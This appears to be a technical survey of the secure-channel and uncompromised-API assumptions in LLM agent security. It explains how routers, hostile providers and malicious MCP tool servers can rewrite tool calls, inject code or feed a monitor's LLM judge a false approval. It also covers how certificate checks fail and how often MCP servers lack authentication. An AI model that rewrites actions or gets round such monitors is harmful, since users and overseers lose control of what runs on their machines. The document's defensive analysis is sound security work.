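# Assuming a secure channel and an uncompromised API between agent hosts, tool servers and LLM providers

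## The parties and messages in one agent request

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program that carries out a task by working in a loop with a language model. The model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a command. The program performs the action and sends the result back to the model, which proposes the next one. The program usually runs on the user's computer and the model in a data centre, so every pass through the loop sends messages across a network, sometimes through machines that belong to neither the user nor the company running the model.

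Research on the security of LLM agents usually makes two assumptions about the messages exchanged between agent hosts, tool servers and LLM providers. The secure-channel assumption is that nobody outside the two intended parties can read, alter, replay or forge their messages. The uncompromised-API assumption is that the endpoint (the address that receives requests to a model through an application programming interface, or API) runs the model it names and returns that model's output unchanged. How safe these assumptions are depends on who handles a message on its way, which a small job can illustrate. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing build, meaning a software project that no longer compiles or passes its automatic checks.

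### Host, tool server, provider and router

The host is the application the user runs, such as OpenAI's Codex CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code or the code editor Cursor. It takes what the user types, sends requests to a model and carries out the actions the model returns, normally on the user's machine and with access to the user's files.

A tool server is a program that gives the host further tools or data, such as access to a database or an email account. Hosts often reach tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Under the design in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation, opens a separate client for each server and passes on only the context that server needs. A tool server can be a process on the user's own computer or a remote service run by someone else. Even a server that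 runs locally may still be someone else's code. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 16,000 servers were publicly available by August 2025 and that community developers had written the vast majority of them.

The provider runs the model and answers requests at an API endpoint. It may be the company that trained the model or a cloud service, such as Amazon Bedrock, that hosts it.

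A router, also called a relay, proxy or gateway, is an intermediary that receives the host's requests and forwards them to a provider. Sometimes the developer's employer runs the router. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code through a gateway* describes a setup in which the gateway issues each developer a credential and holds a single credential for the company's account with the provider, which keeps budgets, usage records and audit logs in one place. Other routers are commercial services run by third parties. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists their attractions as lower prices, convenient payment and access to models that are unavailable in the user's region. Developers also use routers to switch between models and to fall back on a second provider when one fails, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026).

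To put a router in the path, a user changes little more than the endpoint address and key in the host's settings. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, looked at the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a large commercial router, and found 25 interactive agents or front ends for which a custom endpoint made sense. Of those, 23 accepted the user's own credentials or a custom endpoint. Because the sample comes from a router's customers, it is better evidence that hosts allow routers than of how many developers use them.

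### One turn of the build-fixing task

Before the developer types anything, the host has collected a list of available tools, some built in and some from tool servers. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts. The model reads the descriptions when it chooses a tool, so whoever writes a description has some influence over that choice. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *MCPThreatHive* that MCP doesn't require these entries to be signed or fixed to a version, so a server can change its descriptions after someone has inspected them.

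The developer now asks for the build fix, and the host assembles a request. According to Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, a Codex request contains standing instructions, the tool list, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any instructions the developer has saved, the current working directory, the conversation so far and finally the new message. The host sends all of it over HTTP, the standard web protocol, with a credential in the header.

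At the provider, a server arranges these pieces into the prompt that the model processes. OpenAI's server fixes the order of the opening items and controls the content of the system message, the part with the highest priority. The response then streams back in small pieces. In the build example it has two parts. One is a sentence for the developer, explaining that the project needs a missing library. The other is a tool call: a structured item that names a tool, here the one that runs shell commands, and gives its arguments, here a command to install lodash, a common JavaScript package. (Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, illustrate their work with the same request and the same package.)

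The project is still unchanged at this point, because the model "never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The host reads the tool call, prompts the developer for approval if its settings require that, and runs the command. It then adds the tool call and the command's output to the conversation and sends a new request. The next response may contain a call to run the build again or to open a file that still produces an error. The turn ends when a response contains a final message and no tool call. According to Bolin, a turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

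Codex resends the whole history with each request instead of referring to an earlier response stored at the provider. Anyone who can read one late request can therefore read most of the session, including source files the agent opened and any password that a command printed. If the provider stores nothing between requests, the latest request is also its only record of what its own model produced earlier and what the developer's machine did with that output.

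OpenAI's models return their reasoning as an encrypted block with a short readable summary. The host stores the block and sends it back as part of the history, but only the provider's server can decrypt it. The models return the tool call in readable form so that the host can act on it.

### What each party can read and change

When the host connects directly to the provider, two parties besides the host affect the exchange: the provider and the tool server. The provider reads every request in full and writes every response. A tool server sees only the arguments the host sends it, but its descriptions and results enter the model's prompt. The network operators in between carry encrypted data. Adding a router changes the path between the host and the provider, but not the links to the tool servers.

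| Step | Direct connection | With a router |
|---|---|---|
| Tool servers send the host their tool descriptions | Each server writes its own; the host can leave tools out | The same, since the router is not on this link |
| Host sends the request, history and tool list | The provider reads everything and builds the prompt | The router reads the request first and can change instructions, history, tools or the choice of model |
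| Provider returns text and a tool call | The provider writes both | The router reads both and can change either before the host receives them |
| Host runs the install command | The host runs the command it received, under its own permission rules | The same, but the command is whatever the router delivered |
| Host sends back the result | The provider reads the output | The router reads the output and can change it, along with the record of the command that produced it |

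A router can affect more than the text of the conversation. Wu and colleagues assume that a relay operator can also change generation settings and report a false model name or a false count of tokens, the units of text by which providers bill. Users can inspect the responses and their account records, but usually not what the router sent upstream. Routers also make legitimate changes, such as converting between providers' formats, reusing stored responses, and switching to a fallback model that the customer has accepted. How often routers abuse their position is a separate question, which can be measured.

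Even a direct connection between a client and a model may pass through other components. *AEX* (2026) lists gateways, reverse proxies (servers that accept connections on behalf of other servers), software that inserts default settings or policy text, and logging services. If the provider runs all of these, a user who already trusts the provider does not need to trust anyone else, but the content is still readable at each of them.

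### What TLS protects, and where it stops

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the standard protocol that encrypts a connection and authenticates the server at its other end. According to Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (July 2026 edition), its purpose is to provide a secure channel "between two communicating peers". In the usual handshake that opens a connection, the two sides agree on fresh secret keys. The server also presents a certificate, which ties a public key to the server's name, and signs the handshake with the matching private key. An impostor without that private key cannot produce the signature.

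After the handshake, TLS splits the traffic into records and encrypts each one so that outsiders cannot read it and the receiver can detect and reject any altered record. Both sides also count the records and feed the count into the encryption, so the receiver rejects replayed or out-of-order records. Rescorla's design goal is for the channel to keep its main properties against an attacker with complete control of the network.

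TLS does not hide the length of messages unless the endpoints add padding. An optional mode called 0-RTT lets a client send data before the handshake finishes. This mode has weaker protection against replay, and the standard forbids applications to use it without first defining which messages are safe to repeat. Client authentication is also optional. Hosts commonly identify themselves with an API key inside the encrypted connection, so the endpoint at the other end receives the key.

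For agents, the larger limit is that TLS protects only one hop. Suppose the developer has configured a router between the host and the provider. The host connects to the router and correctly accepts its certificate, because the router is the server the host was configured to reach. The router decrypts the request, a step called TLS termination, and then sends it to the provider, changed or unchanged, over a second TLS connection. Even when both connections fully comply with the TLS standard, the host has no evidence that the response it received is the one the provider sent.

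Luo and colleagues compare this with the classic man-in-the-middle attack, in which an outsider has to break the encryption, forge a certificate or hijack network routes to access the traffic. A router doesn't have to do any of this because the user put it in the middle. Stronger encryption on either hop would not change what the router can do.

A remote tool server can have its own TLS connection to the host, while a local one typically exchanges data with the host through the operating system, without TLS. A secure connection between the host and the LLM provider doesn't show that either of these channels is secure.

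### Why the tool call matters most

A router that altered only the explanatory sentence in the build example could mislead the developer, but the developer would still have to act on the sentence for it to do harm. If the router altered the package name in the tool call, the host would install a different package, and that package's code would be on the developer's machine within seconds. Xie and colleagues write that a tool call that a coding agent executes "carries the same authority as the developer".

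Luo and colleagues write a response as *r* = (*x*, *c*), where *x* is the text for the reader and *c* determines the action. The host computes exec(*c*). A careful host would do so only if auth<sub>S</sub>(*c*) = 1, that is, only if *c* really came from the model *S*. On a direct connection no host performs this check, and the omission does little harm because no third party can write *c*. With a router in the path, the host may receive some other *c*′ and will compute exec(*c*′) if *c*′ fits the tool's schema. Luo and colleagues name Claude Code, Cursor, Cline and Continue among the hosts that act on tool calls without checking their origin.

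Many hosts also ask for approval before running a command, and some confine commands to a sandbox, a restricted environment with limited access to files and the network. These protections help, but unevenly. The approval prompt shows the command as it arrived, and a developer waiting for a build to be fixed has good reason to approve a package installation. Codex applies its sandbox only to its own shell tool, so tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

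Some tools run on the provider's own servers. Anthropic, for example, runs web searches and some code execution this way, and the action is normally complete before the response leaves its servers. A router that edits the response can then falsify the report of the action but can't change the action itself.

### Threat models and the trusted computing base

Whether an agent is secure against any of this depends on the threat model, which states who the attacker is, what the attacker can do, and which parties the analysis trusts. Zhao and colleagues consider an attacker who writes a malicious tool server and publishes it under an appealing description. The attacker controls the server's code and documentation, and aims to compromise the machine it runs on, manipulate the model or deceive the user. They assume the user, the model and the host are benign. In the build example, this attacker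 could plant a misleading tool description but could not tamper with the tool call on its way from provider to host. Wu and colleagues instead consider a malicious relay operator, who can read and modify requests and responses. They assume the client and the encrypted connections are sound. Under this second threat model, a host that resists every malicious tool server could still install the wrong package.

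The trusted computing base is everything that must behave correctly for a security guarantee to hold. "Trusted" here means relied upon, not necessarily trustworthy. If the guarantee is that the host runs the command the model produced, the trusted computing base for a direct connection contains the host and its operating system, the TLS software at both ends, the authorities that issue certificates, and the provider's own gateways and model servers. A router adds its software, the machine it runs on, its operator and anyone else with administrative access to it. Routers can also forward to other routers. Wu and colleagues note that the final response may then show that something went wrong without showing which intermediary caused it.

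## What threat models assume about the channel and the API

Papers on agent security tend to state their assumptions about the channel and the provider in only a sentence or two of the threat model. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) studied how malicious tool servers get into public directories and what those servers can do once a user connects one. They assume in a single sentence that the models, which hosts reach through official APIs, are "uncompromised" and that the communication between hosts, servers and LLMs is "secure".

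This assumption is a reasonable way to keep a study focused on tool servers, but it combines several separate claims. A defence built on it may depend on some of them much more than others.

### How papers state the assumption

*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) treats attacks on the channels between models and tools as out of scope, on the grounds that "mature techniques such as TLS" can deal with them. The paper addresses indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, and the model follows them. Its design, called an f-secure system, splits the agent into a planner model, which chooses the steps and sees only trusted information, and a separate executor, which carries out the steps and may handle any information. The paper assumes the attacker can write anything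 in untrusted web pages and emails but cannot change the user's request, the system's code or the tools.

Several later papers state the assumption without arguing for it. Zhao and colleagues treat every party except the malicious server as benign and specify that the model has no implanted backdoors. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's actions with records of earlier legitimate runs. It assumes that whatever the agent retrieves arrives untampered, and it excludes man-in-the-middle attacks and DNS spoofing (false answers to lookups of a server's network address). *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) intercepts a coding agent's requests to the operating system. It trusts the LLM provider and states that the attacker "cannot modify or listen in on" the agent's requests to the provider.

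Other papers place the provider's systems in the trusted computing base. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that users direct through messaging apps. Its trusted components include the model's weights and the infrastructure that runs the model. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey, also keeps the model's weights in the trusted base. One of its five classes of attacker is "Compromised API/Service", but the examples it gives are services such as email and cloud storage.

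*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that distrusts almost everything except the LLM provider. The agent runs inside a virtual machine, and a monitor outside it inspects every file and network operation that crosses the boundary. The monitor can release an operation, refuse it, or hold it until its consequences are clearer. The attacker controls content that the agent reads, and the paper also allows that the agent and its model may be "fully adversarial". An agent that uses a frontier model has to connect to a data centre, so the paper treats the connection to the provider as "an internal channel" and assumes that the provider does not collude with the attacker. It notes that anyone who runs the model inside the isolated environment can drop this assumption.

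### Five claims in one assumption

| Claim | How it can fail | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| **Identity:** the host reaches the party it intends | An impostor obtains a certificate for the provider's name, or the host skips the certificate check | Everything the host sends on that connection, and the ability to write the replies |
| **Privacy and integrity:** nobody else reads or alters the messages | A router edits a tool call or copies a password from the conversation | The user's code and secrets, and actions on the user's machine |
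| **Traffic shape:** size and timing reveal nothing important | An observer records the lengths and intervals of encrypted messages | Clues about the content, but no way to change it |
| **Endpoint honesty:** the endpoint runs the named model and returns its output | An operator substitutes a cheaper model, or an intruder at the provider writes the responses | The price difference, or influence over every agent that uses the endpoint |
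| **Control of keys and addresses:** both are in the right hands | An API key leaks, or someone puts a false address in the host's settings | Use of the victim's account, or whole sessions delivered over a valid TLS connection |

The secure-channel assumption covers identity, privacy, integrity and, on a strict reading, traffic shape. The uncompromised-API assumption is that the endpoints are honest. Both depend on control of keys and addresses, which is easy to overlook because these are managed in settings files and accounts, not in the messages.

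Li and Gao found that configuration examples on one public directory could expose server owners' access tokens. An attacker with such a token could insert malicious tool descriptions into a previously harmless server. The host's connection to that server would still be private and unaltered, but this would offer little protection because the owner would have lost control of the server. Zhao and colleagues describe a simpler case, in which the user copies a malicious server's address into the host's settings and all communication goes to the attacker from then on.

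Some of these failures have already been documented. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou et al., 2026) tested 428 routers. Nine injected malicious code into responses, and 17 touched cloud credentials planted as bait. In a separate test, a leaked OpenAI key was used to generate 100 million tokens.

### Why researchers make the assumption

Assuming a secure channel and an uncompromised API lets a study measure prompt injection separately from other attacks. Joos and Pradel ran 340 attacks on a coding agent, using text in the task description, malicious tools, scripts planted on the machine and poisoned code repositories. Their defence, AgentBouncer, reduced the success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%. If the attacker had also been able to rewrite the model's tool calls in transit, those figures wouldn't show how well the defence works against a poisoned repository. Prompt injection is also the easier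 attack, since it may take only a web page that the agent happens to read, whereas an outsider who wants to alter messages in transit has to get past TLS.

TLS itself is mature, and a paper about agents would gain little by testing it again.

A hostile provider is harder to defend against because its bad advice can look like an ordinary mistake. *VeriRouter* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about routers, noting that a client that gets a bad response cannot tell whether the router misbehaved or the model did poorly. The surest protection against a hostile provider is to run a model locally, but then the research is no longer about agents that use the best hosted models. Trusting the provider and stating that assumption is therefore a defensible decision.

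The argument for making these assumptions to isolate one problem is strong, provided that readers treat the results as conditional on them. The arguments about TLS and hostile providers prove less than they seem to.

### What TLS covers

Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao name the protections they expect from TLS. It could authenticate the vendors of the models and tools, and it could keep communications confidential and intact. In the table's terms, these are identity, and privacy and integrity. On a direct connection TLS does supply both, as long as the host checks certificates and no certificate authority issues one to the wrong party. (Xie and colleagues, whose router runs in attested hardware, explicitly leave wrongly issued certificates outside their threat model.)

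TLS alone does not support every claim in the assumption of a secure channel and an uncompromised API. Message lengths and timing stay visible to anyone watching the network. A certificate does not identify the model that the server runs. If the host's settings contain an attacker's address with a valid certificate, the host will connect over TLS and send the attacker its API key.

With a router in the path, the host can still confirm that it has reached the router, but the claim of privacy and integrity no longer holds, because TLS "authenticates each hop but provides no end-to-end provenance" (Luo and colleagues).

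The security of the channel between an MCP client and a tool server depends on how the server is deployed. According to *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), a local server stays inside the host's own trust boundary, while a remote one has the same transport-security requirements as any web application. *MCPGuard* (2025) credits MCP itself with establishing a "secure, trusted communication channel" between clients and servers, which overstates what the protocol guarantees. The taxonomy in *MCP-DPT* (2026) gives transport its own layer because a compromise there can "silently subvert otherwise correct behavior" in the client, host or server.

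### What happens to a guarantee when a claim fails

The f-secure design comes with a proof, which makes the effect of a failed claim easy to trace. Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao describe a run of the agent as a sequence of steps. In an ordinary agent, the model *M* chooses step *s*<sub>i</sub> from the user's request *q*, the earlier steps and their outputs *o*:

*s*<sub>i</sub> = *M*(*q*, *s*<sub>1</sub> … *s*<sub>i−1</sub>, *o*<sub>1</sub> … *o*<sub>i−1</sub>)

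A malicious email can enter one of the outputs and influence the next step. In an f-secure system, a security monitor stops the planner from seeing any output that untrusted content has influenced. Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao prove that an attacker who controls only untrusted content cannot affect the sequence of steps, a property they call execution trace non-compromise.

Suppose a router receives *s*<sub>i</sub> from the model and delivers a different step, *s*<sub>i</sub>′. Every input to the planner was clean and the planner chose correctly, but the executor carries out *s*<sub>i</sub>′. The monitor first checks each step for correct field names, values and types, but a well-formed replacement passes. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to this system because one of its premises is false.

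Defences that track where data came from have a similar weakness on the tool side. Sequeira and colleagues count an email program's own contact list as a trusted source. If someone changed an address in the list on its way to the agent, the false address would still be labelled trusted.

Kairos, by Hempel and colleagues, is less vulnerable because its threat model already includes an adversarial agent. It enforces what it calls confinement, which means that nothing takes effect outside the virtual machine until the monitor releases it. If a router rewrites a tool call, the resulting file write or network request still has to pass the monitor. A hostile provider or router can do more damage to authorization, the step that decides what to release. Authorization relies on tracing the origin of the values in each operation, and for this purpose Kairos assumes that the agent doesn't deliberately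 disguise them. Someone who writes the model's responses could instruct the agent to disguise them.

Secrets can leak too, because the connection to the provider counts as internal and the monitor does not restrict what the agent puts in its prompts. A hostile provider or a router on the same connection can read any secret in those prompts.

Some defences depend on the API a second time, because they ask a language model whether to allow an action. AgentBouncer does this when its fixed rules and stored decisions don't settle a case, and Sequeira and colleagues do it when their other checks don't. If those questions go through the same router as the agent's own requests, the router's operator can write both the harmful tool call and the verdict that approves it. By default, Kairos also asks a model to judge operations, but only those that its written policy leaves undecided. Whoever deploys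 Kairos can remove this dependence by refusing all such operations, but that strict configuration completed only 42.7% of benign tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under prompt injection, against 85.1% for the full system.

A threat model can at least state such dependences. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing large groups of agents, names one of them, "Upstream Model Provider Honesty", as an assumption and explains what follows if it fails. A hidden bias in a provider's model could simultaneously compromise every agent that uses it, which would defeat checks that rely on agents differing from one another. As a remedy, *AgentCity* proposes spreading the agents across several providers.

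### Work that drops one claim and keeps another

The idea of a hostile intermediary predates the current router market. *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied a shopping chatbot whose developer secretly altered customers' questions before sending them to the model. In a manual check, 99% of GPT-4's answers showed the bias the developer wanted, compared with none when the developer left the questions alone. Jiang and colleagues dropped the assumption that nobody alters the messages, but still assumed that the LLM provider at the other end was benign.

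The 2026 studies of routers mostly exclude a malicious provider from their threat models. Xie and colleagues assume an honest provider and an honest model, and *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* also assumes an honest provider in its experiments. Luo and colleagues exclude both attacks on TLS itself and attacks by a provider that controls the model's weights.

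Yao and colleagues list "honest, non-colluding model providers" among the conditions of a theorem. In their setting, a client sends a request to a router, which picks a model *M*, may add text of its own, and forwards the resulting request *R*<sub>m</sub> to *M*'s provider. The client should accept the response *Y* only if *M* was an eligible choice, the router's additions were permissible, and *Y* = *M*(*R*<sub>m</sub>), meaning that *Y* is the model's output. To check the last of these, the client relies on the provider's signature, which shows only that the provider sent *Y* in answer to *R*<sub>m</sub>. The client must also assume that the provider is honest to conclude that *M* produced *Y*. Yao and colleagues further assume that the link between router and provider is authenticated and confidential.

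*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) treats the operator of the machine on which the agent runs as untrusted, because the operator may swap models or invent outputs. It aims to let outsiders check that an output came from the agent named as its source. To do this, it assumes that each outside service, including the LLM API, behaves as specified, and it leaves collusion with those services out of scope.

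This pattern exists because researchers need the original response to show that an intermediary changed it, and the provider has the original. They can therefore learn a good deal about routers from router studies without establishing whether the original deserved trust.

A few designs from 2026 do not assume an honest provider. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), the cloud-hosted model is "potentially byzantine", meaning it may behave in any way, including cooperating fully with an attacker. The agent must write its actions as code, and a compiler rejects code that exceeds the agent's permissions. Classified data goes only to an optional local model. *Agent libOS* (2026) assumes that the adversary can control the model's output and the responses of remote providers. In *Trident* (2026), the trusted computing base contains no LLM, and every guarantee depends on a monitor that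 works the same way whatever the models produce.

So defences can survive a hostile provider if they are meant only to limit what the agent does. Such a limit can hold no matter who wrote the tool call, but it does not make the work correct. For instance, if the rules allow the agent to install packages, the host can't tell from them whether the build needed a particular package. These designs also depend on trusted parties. *Trident* relies on tools to follow their specifications and honestly report facts such as who sent an email. A dishonest tool server could violate that condition, as could someone who tampers with the connection to an honest one.

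## Attacks on the connections to providers and tool servers

An outside attacker can record the encrypted traffic between a host and a provider, but normally has to impersonate the provider to read or change it. This requires a position on the network path and a certificate that the host will accept. With both, the attacker can decrypt each request, copy the API key and forward the request to the real provider over another connection, so the session looks normal at both ends.

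An attacker may easily get onto the network path. Whoever runs the wireless network in a café or hotel is already on it. The certificate check usually stops the attack, but it can fail in several ways.

### How the certificate check fails

Developers sometimes turn off the certificate check when a test server or company network presents a certificate that the host doesn't recognize. The connection fails, and the quickest fix is a setting that makes the program accept any certificate. In some programming environments, this setting covers every connection the program makes, including the one to the provider, and it stays in force long after the original error is gone. The host still encrypts its traffic, but any attacker on the network path could be the one it has agreed the keys with. Developers can avoid this by leaving the check on and adding the unfamiliar certificate to the computer's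 trusted list.

Companies often inspect their employees' encrypted traffic for malware and leaked data. Administrators install a root certificate on every computer, which adds the company to the authorities the computer trusts. An inspection device then uses the matching private key to produce a certificate for each site an employee visits. The employer has authorized this, but anyone who steals the private key can impersonate any provider to every computer that trusts the root. In 2015, security researchers found that Lenovo had sold laptops with advertising software called Superfish, which installed the same root certificate and private key on every machine. Someone who extracted the key from one laptop could use it against the others. An attacker could also install a new root on the developer's computer, but that usually takes administrator rights, and a person with those rights can alter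 the host directly.

Some applications guard against false certificates by pinning, which means accepting only particular keys or certificate authorities for a given server. Pinning would also block legitimate inspection, so a company that sells a coding agent to businesses has a reason to leave it out. Its customers can instead exempt the provider's address from inspection and keep the private key in hardware that does not export it.

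A certificate authority can also issue a certificate for the provider's name to the wrong person. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and produced a certificate for Google's domains, which attackers used to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Browsers accepted it because they trusted DigiNotar. The main safeguard today is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of issued certificates. Chrome and Safari reject a publicly trusted certificate that comes without proof of logging, and a provider can watch the logs for certificates it never requested. Coding agents mostly run outside the browser, and the TLS libraries they use generally don't check for that proof, so the logs don't stop the host from accepting a false certificate.

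Attackers far from the developer can redirect the host's traffic to themselves. They can answer its DNS lookup with a false address or hijack a route. Networks announce to each other which addresses they can reach, and a false announcement may draw traffic to the wrong network. Neither method produces a valid certificate. When attackers hijacked routes in 2018 to impersonate MyEtherWallet, a cryptocurrency service, visitors saw a browser warning, and the attackers could rob only those who clicked past it. A host that checks certificates would report a failed connection.

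A hijack can, however, help an attacker obtain a certificate. Certificate authorities usually issue one to anybody who can show control of the domain, and they test this over the same DNS and routes. In 2022 attackers diverted traffic meant for a server of the South Korean company Kakao, obtained a valid certificate for its name, and delivered altered code to users of KLAYswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, without triggering a warning. Authorities now have to repeat the test from several points on the internet, so a hijack that affects only one region should fail. Domain owners can also sign their DNS records, and network operators can reject route announcements from networks that have no right to the addresses.

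### The December 2026 cryptography disclosure

None of these attacks breaks the mathematics behind TLS. On 5 December 2026, however, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". Researchers at the two companies had found them separately in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics and have always existed, so a patch that keeps the same algorithm may not remove them. According to the statement, they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. NIST chose those standards to withstand quantum computers, and they rest on different mathematics.

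The statement does not name any algorithm. The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and have restricted access to the findings. They are adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

The government issued two notices on 2 December that differ in tone. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) quotes one by the National Security Agency (NSA) alone, which calls the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information." The other, which the NSA issued with two more federal bodies, found no immediate and widespread threat. The notices can both be true if an attack is possible but still expensive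 or slow, though neither gives enough detail to establish whether that is the case. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026), no general collapse of cryptography is imminent, though the companies want everyone to migrate faster.

The risk to agent traffic depends largely on which part of TLS is affected, if any. NIST's post-quantum standards replace the methods for agreeing on keys and for signing, not the cipher that then encrypts the data. Since the companies recommend those standards as the remedy, the weaknesses are probably in key agreement, signatures or both. A weakness in signatures would let an attacker forge a certificate or impersonate a provider in new connections, but not decrypt recordings of old ones, because TLS 1.3 uses the signature only to authenticate the handshake.

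A weakness in key agreement would be worse for anyone whose traffic has already been recorded. The recording contains the public half of the key exchange, so an attacker who could solve the underlying problem could recover the session keys and decrypt everything sent after the exchange. The joint statement does not address recorded traffic. As Bolin's account of Codex shows, a single request late in a coding session can contain most of that session. If an attacker decrypts that request, the developer can change any password in it but cannot make the source code secret again.

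Many TLS connections already combine an older elliptic-curve method with ML-KEM, NIST's post-quantum standard for key agreement, and derive the session keys from both. An attacker would have to break both methods to read a recording of such a connection. The host gets this protection only if its TLS library and the provider's server both support it, and sessions recorded earlier remain unprotected by it. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their target for migrating their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. That will cover the provider's end of the link, but users also have to update their hosts, and the many independent operators of tool servers have to migrate on their own.

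### How hosts connect to tool servers

MCP defines two standard transports, which expose a tool server to different attackers. With stdio (standard input and output), the host starts the tool server as a process on the same computer, writes messages to its input and reads replies from its output, so there is no network connection to intercept. Model Context Protocol (2025) allows only valid MCP messages on these two streams. The danger is the server program itself, which runs under the user's identity and inherits the user's files and environment (Padilla, 2026, *Exposed by Design*). *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) says the server should also get any credentials it needs from that environment.

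The other transport, Streamable HTTP, is for servers that run independently and may serve many clients. The client sends each message as a separate HTTP request, and the server answers with a single reply or a stream. Such a server can control access with OAuth, a common standard for delegated login. The user logs in at an authorization server, so the tool server never receives the password. The authorization server then gives the client an access token to present to the tool server.

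The current specification dates from 28 July 2026. The table below combines the main security rules for HTTP servers from Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), authorization page and *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026). "Should" is weaker than "must" and allows exceptions.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Origin | Servers **must** check the Origin header, in which a browser names the site behind a request, and refuse an invalid one |
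| Network exposure | A server on the user's own machine **should** accept connections only from that machine |
| Authentication | Servers **should** authenticate all connections, but support for the OAuth scheme is **optional** |
| Tokens | Servers that use the scheme **must** accept only tokens issued for them and **must not** pass those tokens on |
| Encryption | Authorization servers **must** use HTTPS (HTTP over TLS) |
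| Sessions | The protocol no longer has any |

A server can therefore offer its tools to anyone on the internet without breaking a mandatory rule. The transport page gives an HTTPS address as an example of a server's endpoint but does not itself require HTTPS.

The July revision also provides for gateways on this link. Every request repeats its method in HTTP headers, along with the tool's name if it is a tool call, so that a gateway can route or authorize the request without reading the message body. If the gateway checked only the header and the server acted only on the body, a client could get a forbidden tool call past the gateway by naming a permitted tool in the header. Model Context Protocol therefore requires any server that processes the body to reject a mismatch. This rule protects against a malicious client but not a malicious gateway, which could rewrite both the header and the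 body.

Another change could let an attacker cause an action to be repeated just by cutting the connection. Earlier versions allowed a client to resume an interrupted stream. Under Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a broken stream loses the request in progress, and the client has to send it again with a new identifier. The server should stop work when the stream closes, but it may already have sent the email or created the cloud server that the agent asked for. TLS would reject a record replayed by an attacker, but it would accept this second request because the client itself sends it, so tools with lasting effects need their own way to recognize duplicates.

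Researchers have paid little attention to MCP's transport layer. *MCP-DPT* maps academic and industry defences onto six layers of the MCP architecture and finds that most concern tools and that transport is among the poorly covered layers.

### Servers that anyone can use

Anyone who can reach an unauthenticated tool server can call its tools directly, without intercepting anybody's session. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, the largest measurement so far, took 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines that index internet-connected systems, sent each an MCP greeting, and confirmed 7,973 live servers. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) exposed their tools without authentication, 29.00% relied on a fixed token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth.

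The researchers then examined a random sample of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, so 40.55% does not estimate the share of servers that put real users at risk. One was a customer-records system its owner meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses (CVE-2025-61510; CVE numbers identify publicly recorded security flaws).

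Padilla tested running servers in July 2026 and reports that 91.8% of the 414 he audited had no OAuth. He counts servers with a fixed API key as lacking OAuth, while the earlier study's 40.55% leaves them out. Including them would raise that figure to 69.55%. The remaining gap may come from differences between the samples, since a test that calls a server's tools can get further with servers that don't require a login.

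Padilla also found 687 tools that offered shell commands without access controls, and 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report. In one case, a server appeared to fetch data from the internal Amazon service that issues cloud credentials. The evidence was indirect, based on the server taking 11.9 seconds to respond instead of the usual 0.3. By May 2026 the scanning company Censys had counted more than 21,000 MCP endpoints on the public internet. The population changes fast, and 41.6% of the servers that Padilla confirmed in one run had disappeared three days later.

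Both studies exclude TLS interception from their threat models. Even without interception, a stranger can edit a customer record through an open server's tools and so change what an honest user's agent reads later.

### Logins that give access to the wrong party

OAuth prevents unauthorized access only if the servers implement it correctly. The same measurement study examined 119 OAuth servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. The researchers confirmed the results of automated checks manually and did not access real users' data. Of the 2,428 servers that used OAuth, the study included only those that let clients register automatically and that the researchers could test from start to finish, so the 119 are not a random sample.

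Automatic registration was the most common problem, affecting 96.6% of the servers. A tool server can't be set up in advance for every coding agent and desktop program that may connect, so many let a client register itself and specify the address that receives the login result. If the authorization server accepts any address, an attacker can register their own and send the victim a login link. The victim sees a genuine login page and approves, and the attacker receives an authorization code that can be exchanged for an access token. The July 2026 specification deprecates this form of registration. The replacement identifies a client by a web address where the developer publishes the client's details, which ties the client to a domain.

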